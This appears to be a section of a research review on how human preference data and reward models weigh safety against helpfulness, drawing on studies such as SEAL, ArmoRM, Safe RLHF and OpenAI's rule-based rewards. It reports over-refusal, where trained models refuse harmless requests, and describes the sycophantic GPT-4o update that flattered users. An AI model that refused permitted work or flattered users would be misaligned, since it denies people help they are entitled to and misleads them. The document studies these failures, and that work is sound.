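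The direction of the effect is clearer for toxicity. Most chosen and rejected responses have toxicity scores close to zero, but highly toxic responses are more common among the rejected ones. The direction has to be inferred from these distributions because the paper reports no signed coefficient for toxicity or refusal, and a gain in AUC does not show the sign of an effect.

When both responses are bad, a human's choice can still reward harm. In one HH-RLHF example, a user asks for pranks to play on a "nerd at school". The rejected answer suggests filling the boy's locker with dog excrement. The chosen one recommends finding someone gullible and tricking them into handing over a wallet or phone. The rater may have found the locker prank more degrading, but the chosen answer advises theft. Labels like this add noise to the safety signal even in a dataset whose raters penalise harm on average.

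### Toxicity and the form of the rating

The sign can also depend on what researchers record from raters. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 7,960 English conversations from PRISM, in which 1,394 people from 74 countries talked with 21 language models. Participants scored two to four responses on a 100-point slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the conversation continued with the model whose response scored highest.

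Google's Perspective API, an automatic text classifier, estimated the probability that each response was toxic, compassionate, well reasoned and so on. It defines toxicity as rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness that would make people leave a discussion. Kyrychenko and colleagues then fitted two regressions with the same features, one to predict whether a response got the highest score in its group and the other to predict the logarithm of the score. Both allow for differences between users, conversations and language models.

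| Feature | Coefficient for getting the highest score | Coefficient for the score itself |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and nuance | +1.036 | +1.217 |
| Curiosity | +0.324 | −0.159 |
| Personal story | −0.441 | −0.650 |
| Toxicity | +0.729 | −0.659 |

More toxic responses had lower scores but a better chance of coming top. Curiosity showed the same reversal. The effect of toxicity on coming top is uncertain, with a 95% credible interval from 0.26 to 1.20. It comes mainly from conversations about controversial topics, where the coefficient is 0.914, and did not reach the researchers' threshold for significance in unguided conversations or those about the user's values. The effect is also modest in practice. Kyrychenko and colleagues report that a rise of ten percentage points in the probability of toxicity increases the odds of coming top by 10.7%, but they calculated this as a tenth of the effect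 of going from 0 to 100%. The logistic model implies an increase of 7.6%.

Both signs can be right if toxic responses divide opinion. For example, one response might score 90 in 60% of conversations and 2 in the other 40%, while a rival always scores 60. The first would win 60% of conversations but average only 54.8. The logarithm widens the gap in averages because it makes the difference between 2 and 60 count for much more than the difference between 60 and 90. The paper does not test this explanation, but it warns that pairwise preference training may lose important detail by simplifying what raters report.

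A reward model could learn either to reward or to penalize toxicity from the same PRISM ratings, depending on whether a developer trains it on pairs or scores. Converting the ratings into pairs of chosen and rejected responses keeps only their order and discards the very low scores some people gave to toxic answers they objected to. Training on the scores themselves would preserve them.

The positive coefficient on toxicity may also reflect raters' dislike of evasion. A toxicity classifier is likely to score a frank answer about abortion or religious violence higher than a polite refusal because of the words the answer uses. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM raters preferred substantive answers on abortion and disliked responses that would not take a position. Kyrychenko and colleagues did not include refusal among their features, so their toxicity coefficient may include some of the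 value that raters place on engagement. A regression with both features would help to settle this.

### The reasons behind the votes

In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) asked GPT-4o to infer the reasons for each vote in 18,319 single-turn comparisons from an early Chatbot Arena dataset. It produced 4,469 distinct reasons. The researchers grouped these into 230 categories and kept the 21 that occur in at least 1% of comparisons.

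| Inferred reason | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 48% |
| Thoroughness | 39% |
| Accuracy | 29% |
| Conciseness | 15% |
| Relevance | 15% |
| Engagement | 11% |
| Innovation | 5% |

These are the seven most common categories (a vote can have several reasons), and none is about safety. That fits a site where many questions are technical and both answers are usually harmless. But counting reasons doesn't measure how much weight a criterion carries when it comes up.

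The method is also poorly suited to detecting a preference against safety, because Vodrahalli and colleagues told GPT-4o to phrase every reason as wanting more of something. If a voter rejects a refusal in favour of a detailed answer to a dangerous question, GPT-4o would likely record the reason as "thoroughness" or "relevance". Those labels could therefore hide the same penalty on refusals that Movva and colleagues measured in later LMArena data.

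To check GPT-4o's reasons, 50 people each looked at 20 comparisons and picked plausible explanations from a list. They selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other reason(s)" in 8.35% of cases. But they had not cast the votes, so they were guessing at the voters' motives, as GPT-4o was. Their agreement makes it credible that the categories describe visible differences between answers. It is weaker evidence about motives a voter might not admit, such as wanting the forbidden answer.

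### Instructions, raters and the responses on offer

Differences in how the datasets were made can explain much of the conflict between LMArena and HH-RLHF. LMArena visitors write prompts for their own purposes and vote for the response they prefer. Those who ask for explicit or illegal material usually want it, and they judge the refusal themselves. For the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked crowdworkers, who had no personal use for the answers, to provoke the model and then pick the more harmful of two responses. Anthropic then inverted their choices, so the less harmful response is labeled as chosen. Similar people could plausibly produce both patterns under the two sets of instructions.

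In the PRISM data, Kyrychenko and colleagues found that people who wrote more toxic prompts gave higher scores to toxic responses, although toxicity lowered scores overall. Language models also tended to echo the toxicity of a prompt, so these users had more toxic responses to reward. A developer who trains a separate reward model for each user could therefore make the language model less safe for people who write toxic prompts.

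Participants under 45 also scored toxic responses lower than older participants did. Professional background may matter more when the stakes are practical. The clinicians in *Preferred, Not Safer* rarely chose the answer they considered more harmful. But their prompts were medical and they rated harmlessness explicitly, so the contrast with LMArena cannot be attributed to their profession alone.

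Datasets collected with identical instructions are not comparable if their responses were generated in different ways. Participants in PRISM and a newer dataset, Community Alignment, were asked to start conversations about their values. PRISM drew its responses from 21 language models, and many of the differences between responses concern whether the model engages with the subject at all. Community Alignment used one model, prompted to write four answers reflecting diverse values. Its responses mostly differ in what they recommend, such as luxury or budget travel.

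Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences (the ways the two responses in a pair differ) from expressed preferences (the differences that predict which one people choose). An analyst can list the measurable preferences before paying for labels, to check whether the pairs differ in harmfulness at all.

A feature can also get a large weight because of the prompts on which it happened to vary. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasise environmental sustainability lose 34 points of win rate. Three-quarters of the raters place themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues conclude that sustainability was irrelevant to most of these prompts. They warn that a reward model could extend the penalty to prompts where sustainability matters. Similarly, if raters prefer responses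 without needless warnings about kitchen knives, a model may learn to drop warnings about mixing medicines.

Developers often combine several preference datasets, so they train one model on conflicting preferences. Movva and colleagues compared five datasets by having a language model mark the same 12 general features in 10,000 pairs from each. Several features raised the predicted win rate in some datasets and lowered it in others. Flippant jokes raise it on Reddit and LMArena but lower it in HH-RLHF, and a critical stance that emphasises harms is popular on Reddit but unpopular in Community Alignment. Plain refusal was not one of the 12, so the opposite results for refusals in LMArena and HH-RLHF come from features extracted separately from each dataset. The descriptions of those features are close but not exact opposites, which makes the difference in sign more reliable than any comparison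 of effect sizes.

### User ratings in the GPT-4o update

User ratings can weaken a safeguard in a deployed product even if nobody decides to lower the safeguard's weight. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published the following month, explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

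The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI treated this as a safety concern, particularly for mental health, but the case does not show a reward model trading harmlessness for relevance or becoming more willing to help with crimes.

It does illustrate how a weight can shrink by dilution. Suppose the primary signal takes two points off a flattering answer, and a new signal based on user ratings adds one. If the two count equally, the net penalty falls from two points to one if they are added, or to half a point if they are averaged. The primary signal has not changed, so an audit of that signal alone would find nothing wrong. OpenAI published no figures for its own signals, and it described the user ratings as one of several changes that may have contributed. Before the release, its offline evaluations had generally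 looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

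## What trained reward models reward

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) measured what a reward model learns from the human choices in HH-RLHF by comparing a model trained with the dataset to one trained without it. Training on HH-RLHF made harmlessness the property with the largest effect on the score. This is the main counterexample to the view that models fitted to overall preferences neglect safety.

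### Before and after training on HH-RLHF

Both models come from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, and have 435 million parameters. One learned only from datasets on answering questions, summarising posts and following instructions, while the other also learned from HH-RLHF. Revel and colleagues had both models score the chosen and the rejected response in each of 160,800 HH-RLHF pairs.

GPT-4 Turbo labelled each conversation with 19 features, most of them yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether the last response was harmless, eloquent or a breach of someone's privacy. A regression then predicted the reward from the features:

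r = a + Σ βₖfₖ + error

Here fₖ is 1 if the response has feature k and 0 if not, and βₖ is the number of points the feature adds when the other features stay the same. Each pair has its own constant a (a "fixed effect"), which accounts for whatever the two responses share, including the prompt. Subtracting one response's equation from the other's removes a, so the coefficients depend only on differences within pairs.

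The preprint, *SEAL* (2024), reports coefficients for 15 of the features. The table shows 11 of them.

| Feature of the response | Coefficient without HH-RLHF | Coefficient with HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | +2.09 |
| Helpful | +0.79 | +1.08 |
| Eloquent | +1.40 | +0.81 |
| Positive in tone (per step: negative, neutral, positive) | +0.59 | +0.77 |
| Refuses the request | −0.12 | +0.61 |
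| Breaks someone's privacy | +0.50 | −1.10 |
| Sexually explicit | +0.20 | −0.62 |
| Discriminatory | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Manipulative | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Honest | −0.26 | −0.17 |
| Coherent | +0.23 | −0.38 |

The rewards span about 14 points in the model without HH-RLHF and 15 in the other, so a change of scale does not explain the differences.

The model without HH-RLHF scored harmful responses, and responses that violated someone's privacy, higher than safe ones. Its training data were meant to teach language tasks, and a harmful response often answers the question, while a safe one may not. A model trained on a target that doesn't measure safety can therefore penalize safety, which is worse than giving it too little weight.

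The coefficients imply an exchange rate for the model trained with HH-RLHF. A harmless but unhelpful response beats a harmful but helpful one by 1.01 points (2.09 − 1.08), which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a 73% chance of winning. If the harmful response is also eloquent and one step more positive in tone, it gains another 1.58 points and wins by 0.57. So even this model, with its large safety weight, can prefer a harmful response if the response is good enough in other ways. (The model itself may treat such pairs differently, since the regression cannot represent a veto.)

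The same coefficients can raise or lower a refusal's score, depending on the prompt. Refusing a harmless question adds 0.61 points but forfeits the 1.08 points for being helpful, so the score falls by about half a point. On a dangerous request, an unhelpful refusal scores 1.62 points higher than a helpful but harmful answer. GPT-4 Turbo classified 4.8% of chosen responses and the same share of rejected ones as refusals. This is far below the 72–73% in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, which suggests that the refusal flag in that paper did catch many apologies and hedges.

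### Rare features and overlapping features

Only 0.6% of chosen responses and 1.2% of rejected ones in HH-RLHF breach someone's privacy. But the dataset is so large that this amounts to about 2,900 responses, enough to estimate the coefficient with a standard error of 0.03. Sprejer and colleagues' aggregators had 2,000 responses in total, of which about 18 would breach privacy at the same rate.

A rare feature explains little of the variation in scores, even when its coefficient is large. Each feature's share of the variance, estimated as its squared coefficient times its variance, is 0.33 for harmlessness, 0.22 for helpfulness, 0.14 for eloquence and 0.01 for privacy. Privacy has a larger coefficient than eloquence but about a thirteenth of its variance share. The estimate ignores overlap between features, but it suggests that harmlessness has the largest variance share of the four as well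 as the largest coefficient.

The negative coefficients for honesty and coherence show why no single coefficient should be read in isolation. The model probably doesn't penalize coherence itself. Coherent answers also tend to be helpful and eloquent, and the reward is attributed to those features instead. Revel and colleagues removed features that the others predicted too well, which reduces the overlap but doesn't eliminate it.

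The safety features also overlap. GPT-4 Turbo would probably label a response that exposes someone's address as both harmful and a breach of privacy. Such a response would score 3.19 points lower (2.09 + 1.10) than one with neither label. Likewise, the discrimination coefficient of −0.21 is only the extra penalty a discriminatory response receives compared with an equally harmful one that does not discriminate.

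### Where the model still disagreed with people

Training on HH-RLHF raised agreement with the human choices from 57% to 74% of pairs. Of all pairs, 26% went from wrong to right and 8% went from right to wrong, while 48% stayed right and 18% stayed wrong. Revel and colleagues tested the trained model on the same data it had learned from, so 74% may overstate its accuracy on new pairs.

The 8% that went the wrong way are not necessarily failures of safety, because GPT-4 Turbo also disagreed with the human labeller on many of the pairs that the reward model got wrong. Revel and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo's helpfulness and harmlessness labels to build a second set of preferences. These labels did not distinguish between the two responses in 73% of pairs. Where they did, they favoured the human's choice in 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both times, 47% of those it newly got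 wrong, and 34% of those it got wrong both times.

Conflict pairs, in which one response is helpful but harmful and the other is harmless but unhelpful, complicate this comparison. The table of labelling rules in the appendix to *SEAL* always ranks the helpful but harmful response higher, although the text also states the opposite rule. If the researchers applied the table, a labeller who chose the safer response counted as disagreeing with GPT-4 Turbo. Agreement with its labels is therefore a poor guide to whether the human made the safe choice.

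The reward model's ranking was more likely to differ from people's when they had rejected a harmless response or a refusal. A large positive weight on harmlessness would produce this pattern on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, where labellers chose the more useful answer. The pattern also fits Siththaranjan and colleagues' finding that a single model trained on both halves has to trade off helpfulness against harmlessness.

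To test sensitivity to style, Revel and colleagues had a language model reword 1% of the pairs while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell by three percentage points, to 71%. Among pairs whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels had not changed, tone was the only significant cause. The reward model was more likely to switch to the wrong response when the chosen response became less positive or the rejected one became more positive. Changes in eloquence had no significant effect.

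The study's labels are a weakness because they come from one language model, GPT-4 Turbo. On a 1% sample, two smaller models largely agreed with it about harmlessness, but their labels for eloquence and tone were sometimes unrelated to GPT-4 Turbo's. The drop in the coefficient of eloquence is therefore less certain than the rise for harmlessness. The harmlessness label is also a yes-or-no answer, so its coefficient averages over mild and severe harm. The study covers only one pair of small models and one dataset from 2022, whose labellers had instructions to judge harm. It shows that a reward model can learn a large safety weight from such preferences, but not that models trained on other preferences do.

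### ArmoRM's changing weights

ArmoRM has no single safety weight, because the weight it gives each quality depends on the prompt. Wang and colleagues built it in two stages on top of an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, which they left unchanged. In the first stage, they trained a linear layer to predict 19 ratings of a response, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, using eight datasets in which raters had scored these qualities separately.

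In the second stage, a small neural network called a gating network learned how to combine the ratings. It receives the prompt and outputs 19 coefficients, none negative, that add up to 1. The final score is

R = Σ gₖ(prompt) × r′ₖ(prompt, response)

where gₖ is the coefficient of rating k and r′ₖ is the rating itself after a correction for length. The gating network learned from ten preference datasets with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

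Suppose response A scores 0.6 higher than response B on helpfulness, and B scores 0.7 higher than A on safety. With invented coefficients that might suit a maths question, 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, A wins by 0.23. If a dangerous prompt reverses the coefficients, B wins by 0.29. Averaging the safety coefficient over a set of prompts would give a small number if most were about maths and a large one if most were dangerous, so the average wouldn't show how the model treats a particular request.

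No training rule requires the network to give safety more weight on dangerous prompts, so it learns to do this only if the preference data reward it. The network also sets the coefficients from the prompt alone. If someone asks an innocent question about a local charity and the answer reveals a volunteer's home address, little in the prompt would lead the network to give safety more weight.

The correction for length makes the safety rating harder to interpret. Most of the 19 ratings correlated strongly with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each:

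r′ₖ = rₖ − λₖ × r(verbosity)

Each correction coefficient λₖ was chosen so that the corrected rating had no correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. That dataset deliberately contains no safety-oriented conversations, and the safest response to a dangerous prompt is often a short refusal. The corrected safety score can therefore still rise or fall with length on dangerous prompts, since the correction was fitted to quite different ones.

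### Whether a rating measures what its name says

A rating called "safety" is trained to predict safety labels, but it may also respond to other qualities. All of ArmoRM's ratings come from the same internal representation of the response. If safe responses in the training data were usually also honest and polite, the representation may not separate these qualities well, and the safety rating will rise with all of them. Raising the safety rating's coefficient would then also reward honesty and politeness. The correlation with verbosity shows that such overlap was substantial before the correction. Removing the effect of length leaves any overlap between safety and honesty in place.

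The published benchmark results for ArmoRM cover only the final score. Good results don't show that the separate ratings are accurate, because the gating network can compensate for a poor rating by giving it little weight or relying on another that carries the same information.

Testing a rating of one quality, such as safety, requires pairs of responses that differ clearly in that quality and hardly at all in others. Ordinary preference pairs are unsuitable because people often choose a response for reasons unrelated to safety, so even a perfect safety rating would predict their choices poorly. Pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer have the opposite problem, because a rating that recognises only the wording of refusals would do very well on them. The best test would include safe answers that are not refusals and harmful answers that begin with an apology.

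### Reading weights from a sparse autoencoder

Another approach finds the criteria inside the model instead of asking raters for them. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents SARM, a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features from a sparse autoencoder. Movva and colleagues used the same kind of network to find features in preference data.

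The autoencoder was first trained on the internal activity of Llama 3, halfway through its layers, using about a billion tokens of general text. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, it has about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. The later layers were then discarded, the autoencoder was frozen, and the rest of the model was trained on about 80,000 preference pairs. Each feature contributes its activation times a learned weight to the reward. GPT-4o described the features after reading passages that activate them.

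| Feature, as described by GPT-4o | Weight × 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +8.01 |
| Ethical considerations, including privacy | +7.06 |
| Derogatory and offensive | −8.28 |
| Harmful actions and advice | −8.77 |

The weights in the table have the signs a developer would want, and those on the safety features are about as large as the one on the technical feature. But this doesn't show that ethics affects SARM's reward almost as much as mathematics does, because the table lists only a few of thousands of features, and a feature's effect also depends on how strongly and how often it is active.

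The feature descriptions are also imprecise. The passages that activate the ethics feature include advice never to request sensitive information by email and the stock phrase "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask," so the feature's positive weight may partly reward a polite ending. One passage that activates the derogatory feature is a fairly mild joke about an American, a Brit and a German in a bar.

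Zhang and colleagues also took the feature most closely associated with safe responses in one dataset, multiplied its weight by a constant and scored the responses in RewardBench 2. Scores rose for the correct responses to safety prompts and barely changed for everything else, including the wrong responses to the same prompts. The feature therefore affects the score, mainly for the responses it should. The experiment did not test whether the change would protect against harmful answers that are unusually relevant or well written.

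### Accuracy on safety pairs is not a weight

Benchmarks measure how often a reward model ranks the safe response first, not how much it penalises harm. Suppose a model scores responses by quality minus a fixed penalty for harm. The table shows how many points the safe response wins by, for two penalties and three kinds of response pair.

| Quality lead of the harmful response | Penalty of 0.5 | Penalty of 3 |
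|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | +3 |
| 1 | −0.5 | +2 |
| 4 | −3.5 | −1 |

On a benchmark where the two responses are equally good apart from safety, both reward models are 100% accurate. The model with the small penalty for harm fails to prefer the safe response once the harmful one is a point better in other respects. Reinforcement learning can push a language model toward harmful responses of this kind.

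Low accuracy doesn't prove that the weight is small, either. A model with a penalty of 3 that fails to detect a fifth of the harmful responses would be at chance on those pairs and about 90% accurate overall. It would rank below the model with a penalty of 0.5 on this benchmark, although it penalizes the harm it detects six times as heavily. A benchmark score mixes perception and prioritization, which Cao and colleagues distinguish.

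### Safety scores on three benchmarks

Reward models' safety scores also depend heavily on the benchmark. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built the *RMB* benchmark from real user prompts, with about 1,000 in its harmlessness part. Fourteen language models wrote the responses, and GPT-4 Turbo rated each response from 1 to 5 against up to five features of a good answer to that prompt. In the pairwise test, a reward model must score the higher-rated response above the lower-rated one. In the best-of-N test, it must score one good response above every response in a set of worse ones.

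The table compares ArmoRM with GPT-4o used as an LLM judge. The RewardBench figures come from Wang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues copied the RewardBench 2 figures from that benchmark's public leaderboard in 2025.

| Test | ArmoRM | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, safety | 92.2% | 86.7% |
| RewardBench 2, safety | 82.2% | 86.2% |
| RMB, harmlessness, pairwise | 66.3% | 81.4% |
| RMB, harmlessness, best-of-N | 49.7% | 68.2% |

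ArmoRM leads on RewardBench, the oldest benchmark, but falls 15 points behind on RMB's pairs. One likely reason is that RewardBench mostly compares refusals with answers, while RMB also compares harmless responses with each other. If two responses are equally harmless, the one that offers more guidance should rank higher, so RMB's harmlessness score partly measures helpfulness.

RMB's labels also limit how high a score can meaningfully be. People who checked a sample agreed with GPT-4 Turbo's harmlessness labels 78% of the time, so GPT-4o's score of 81.4% may be close to the practical maximum. GPT-4o may also have an advantage because a related model produced the labels. On the other hand, LLM judges were prompted to choose the response that "follows the user's instructions and answers the user's question better", and then to consider both harmlessness and helpfulness, which could have led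 some to choose a compliant answer.

Many reward models do well on safety in RewardBench 2. The 2025 figures include 97.6% for RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, 94.2% for a Skywork model of the same size and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge, while SARM's largest version scored 91.3%. The same four models scored only 36–43% on following precise instructions. However, the model that Movva and colleagues trained on LMArena votes chose correctly on 8.9% of the safety items. It started from a 3-billion-parameter language model, but small size alone does not explain its low score, because a SARM version built on a language model of that size scored 87.3%.

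### Is there a trade-off between judging helpfulness and judging harmlessness?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that it is hard for reward models to judge both helpfulness and harmlessness well. Among ten of the strongest models, the rank correlation between their helpfulness and harmlessness scores was −0.57. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, ranked first of the ten on helpfulness and last on harmlessness in the best-of-N tests.

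The negative correlation may come from selecting models with high overall scores. A model that is weak on one part must be strong on the other to reach the top group, which tends to create a negative correlation even if none exists in general. Across all 19 models on RMB's leaderboard, the correlation is +0.55, so models that judge helpfulness well usually judge harmlessness well too, perhaps because both require understanding the text. With only ten models, chance could also produce a correlation of −0.57.

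There could still be a real trade-off among the best models. Helpfulness data favour detailed answers and harmlessness data often favour refusals, so a model that relies on these surface features will do well on one part at the expense of the other. But the ranks measure accuracy on two separate sets of prompts, so they do not show how any of these models would score a pair in which one response is more helpful and the other more harmless.

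### Privacy and social bias

The evidence on privacy is mixed. In SEAL, training on HH-RLHF turned a reward for breaking privacy into a penalty of 1.10 points. But Zhou and colleagues find that reward models are poor at telling better responses from worse ones on prompts about privacy and intellectual property. On prompts about sex, some models scored over 70% and others below chance.

A poor score on RMB's privacy prompts does not necessarily mean that a reward model tolerates breaches of privacy. In one example, a user asks for an ex-partner's new address and phone number. The answer labelled better urges respect for the ex-partner's privacy, but also suggests mutual friends, public records and a private investigator if the user has a legitimate reason. The answer labelled worse is a one-line refusal. A reward model that prefers the refusal is marked wrong, although the refusal arguably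 protects the ex-partner better.

There is even less evidence about social bias. SEAL provides one coefficient, −0.21 for discriminatory content, but the coefficient for harmlessness probably includes much of the penalty on such content. The features that Zhang and colleagues describe include offensive language but do not separate prejudice from other insults.

A reward model can penalise prejudiced statements and still be biased, for instance by scoring a correct answer lower when it is written in African American English. The coefficient for discriminatory content does not measure this bias. A direct test would compare scores for pairs of responses that differ only in dialect, or only in the group that a name or description suggests. If the meaning and quality are the same, any consistent gap in the scores is bias.

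In SEAL, conversations in which GPT-4 Turbo rated the user's vocabulary as normal or high in quality scored 0.21 points higher than the others. This is almost no evidence of how the reward model treats people who write in a dialect or a second language, because the regression compares two versions of the same conversation, in which the user's words are mostly identical. The vocabulary rating can differ between the two versions only if they diverged earlier in the conversation or GPT-4 Turbo labelled the same words inconsistently.

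## Experiments that change the training data or set the weights

Most of the studies so far examine models and datasets as they are, so the weight they report for safety may partly reflect something correlated with safety. Experiments that change the training data or the penalty on harm and then retrain the model can show causation. They also have to track both how often the model helps with dangerous requests and how often it refuses harmless ones, which researchers call over-refusal. A change that reduces one often increases the other.

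### Reweighting pairs to reduce a preference for length

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, tried to stop a reward model from favouring long, heavily formatted answers. They trained the model from the language model Gemma 2 9B on about 75,000 preference pairs from the public dataset Skywork-Reward-Preference. They tested it on RM-Bench, which has a better and a worse answer to each of 1,327 prompts, with each answer written in three styles ranging from short to long and formatted. A comparison is easy when the better answer is the longer or more formatted one, and hard when the worse answer is. The model chose the better answer in 87.6% of easy comparisons but only 42.4% of hard ones.

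RM-Bench has two kinds of safety prompt. Some are harmful, and the better response refuses them. The others, called safety-response prompts, sound alarming but are harmless, and the better response answers them. One example is a question about how to kill an enemy in a video game.

To choose new weights for the training pairs, the researchers first estimated how each pair affects the benchmark. They made 400 slightly altered copies of the trained model, keeping each one close to the original and reasonably good at its training task. They then measured how the copies' losses (their errors, as the training objective counts them) varied together. The susceptibility of a benchmark loss φ to training pair j is

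χⱼ = −Cov(φ, ℓⱼ − L)

where ℓⱼ is a copy's loss on pair j, L is its average loss on the training data, and the covariance is taken over the copies. Suppose the copies that do better on pair j also tend to do better on the hard comparisons. Then χⱼ is negative, and giving pair j more weight should lower the loss on hard comparisons. This predicts the effect of every pair without retraining the model once per pair, although the estimates still took about 2,000 GPU-hours.

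The next step, called patterning, runs the calculation backwards. The researchers specified the change they wanted: a higher loss on easy comparisons and a lower one on hard comparisons and on those with matching styles, in the proportions 2, −2 and −1. Each pair then gets the weight

ρⱼ = 1 + αsⱼ

where the sⱼ are the smallest adjustments that should produce this change and α sets their strength. About 5% of the weights came out negative. For those pairs, the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses and used the weight without its minus sign. Finally, they trained a new reward model on the reweighted data.

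The table shows accuracy before and after, averaged over five training runs. The last column comes from a follow-up experiment that reset the weights of 2,112 pairs to 1.

| Comparisons | Original data | Reweighted | Reweighted, 2,112 pairs restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of RM-Bench, hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 57.0% |
| All of RM-Bench, easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 76.7% |
| Safety-response, easy | 96.3% | 52.2% | 83.0% |
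| Safety-response, matching styles | 92.2% | 75.4% | 87.7% |
| Safety-response, hard | 74.9% | 89.1% | 92.8% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 76.0% |

Reweighting raised accuracy on hard comparisons by 14.2 points but lowered it on easy safety-response comparisons by 44.1 points. In those easy comparisons, the better response is a full answer and the worse one is a shorter refusal, and the reweighted model scored the refusal higher about half the time. Reweighting made the model favor over-refusal more without making it more tolerant of harm. On truly harmful prompts, its accuracy fell by 6.3 points on easy comparisons and rose by 0.7 and 2.9 points on the matching and hard ones.

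### The pairs that teach a model not to refuse

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues looked for training pairs that resemble the comparisons the model now got wrong. In 2,112 pairs, the rejected response is a refusal and the chosen one is a non-refusal more than twice as long. In one, the user wants a story scene in which two characters put out a campfire, and the rejected response declines to describe how to smother a campfire.

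These pairs had an average weight of 0.27 after reweighting, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. The weight was negative for 27% of them, so about 580 pairs now trained the model to prefer the refusal. Length explains only part of the reduction, because pairs with a similar difference in length but no rejected refusal had an average weight of 0.56.

Restoring the 2,112 weights and retraining cut the loss on easy safety-response comparisons from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the gain on hard comparisons remained. Nothing else in the procedure changed, so the experiment shows that 2.8% of the training pairs caused about 70% of the loss.

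The training against refusing harmless requests therefore depends on only 2,112 pairs, and 93% of them come from WildGuard, a safety dataset that supplies 9% of all training pairs. A developer who reduced WildGuard's weight to correct a length bias could remove most of this training without noticing.

The experiment doesn't show how many pairs a model needs to learn to penalise harm. The dataset also contains 2,384 pairs in which only the chosen response is a refusal. Their average weight hardly changed (0.96), so the experiment didn't test their influence.

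When the researchers set separate targets for chat, code, maths and the two kinds of safety prompt, they avoided most of the damage, and accuracy on easy safety-response comparisons fell by only 1.7 points. But the gain on hard comparisons shrank to 10.2 points, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points instead of 1.4. The researchers used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure success, which probably makes both versions look better than they are. The adjustments were also much larger than the method's linear approximation can justify, so their success is an empirical result and may not carry over to other targets.

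### An imbalance in one percent of the data

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI found a similar sensitivity by accident in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They added human safety comparisons to a reward model's training data, where they made up about 1% of the total. The language model trained with that reward model had a perfect safety score but refused every harmless request in the evaluation.

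The annotators had rated four responses to each prompt, but only a third of the data for harmless prompts included a refusal as a bad example. Across the whole dataset, three times as many refusals were marked good as bad. As a result, the reward model scored refusals of harmless requests almost as high as helpful answers. For every harmless prompt, the researchers replaced one of the weaker responses with a refusal and trained again. The new language model no longer refused everything, but it still refused harmless requests more often than one trained without safety data.

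The missing examples alone were enough to produce this result, because a reward model trained on few examples of bad refusals is unlikely to learn to score refusals low. Nobody had changed a safety weight or told annotators to prefer refusals.

### Safe RLHF: a reward, a cost and a multiplier

Instead of correcting the data behind a single score, a developer can keep helpfulness and safety apart until reinforcement learning begins. *Safe RLHF* does this in five steps:

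1. Annotators label each response safe or unsafe after checking 14 categories of harm, then give their separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness.
2. A reward model R learns from the helpfulness rankings alone.
3. A cost model C learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. It gives more harmful responses a higher cost.
4. The language model trains to get the highest average reward it can while keeping the average cost below a limit.
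5. A number called a Lagrange multiplier, λ, enforces the limit. The language model maximises the average of R − λC, and λ rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls when it is under.

The cost model needs a fixed zero point, because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between scores and can't define a limit. If h is the more harmful response in a pair and l the less harmful one, its loss is

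−log σ(C(h) − C(l)) − log σ(sₕC(h)) − log σ(sₗC(l))

where σ is the logistic function and s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The other two push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

The multiplier λ acts as the weight on safety. Suppose a harmful answer has a reward of 5 and a cost of 3, and a refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of −2. The harmful answer has 4 more points of reward but 5 more points of cost, so the refusal scores higher overall once λ passes 0.8. If the model keeps producing such harmful answers, its average cost stays high and λ keeps rising until it passes that threshold.

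Three rounds of this training on Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, reduced the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts from 53.08% to 2.45%, according to human labels. Elo scores based on human evaluations rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which correspond to win rates of about 89% and 80% against the original model. But many of the evaluation prompts were about safety, and the main results don't show how often the model refused harmless requests. The second and third rounds also added prompts researchers had used to try to provoke the model, so the gains can't be attributed to the multiplier alone.

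To compare the multiplier more directly with fixed weights, the researchers trained models to maximise R − νC with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. Values of 0.5 and below, or 5 and above, improved one objective at the expense of the other. With ν at 1 or 2, the models improved on both, but by less than with the changing multiplier.

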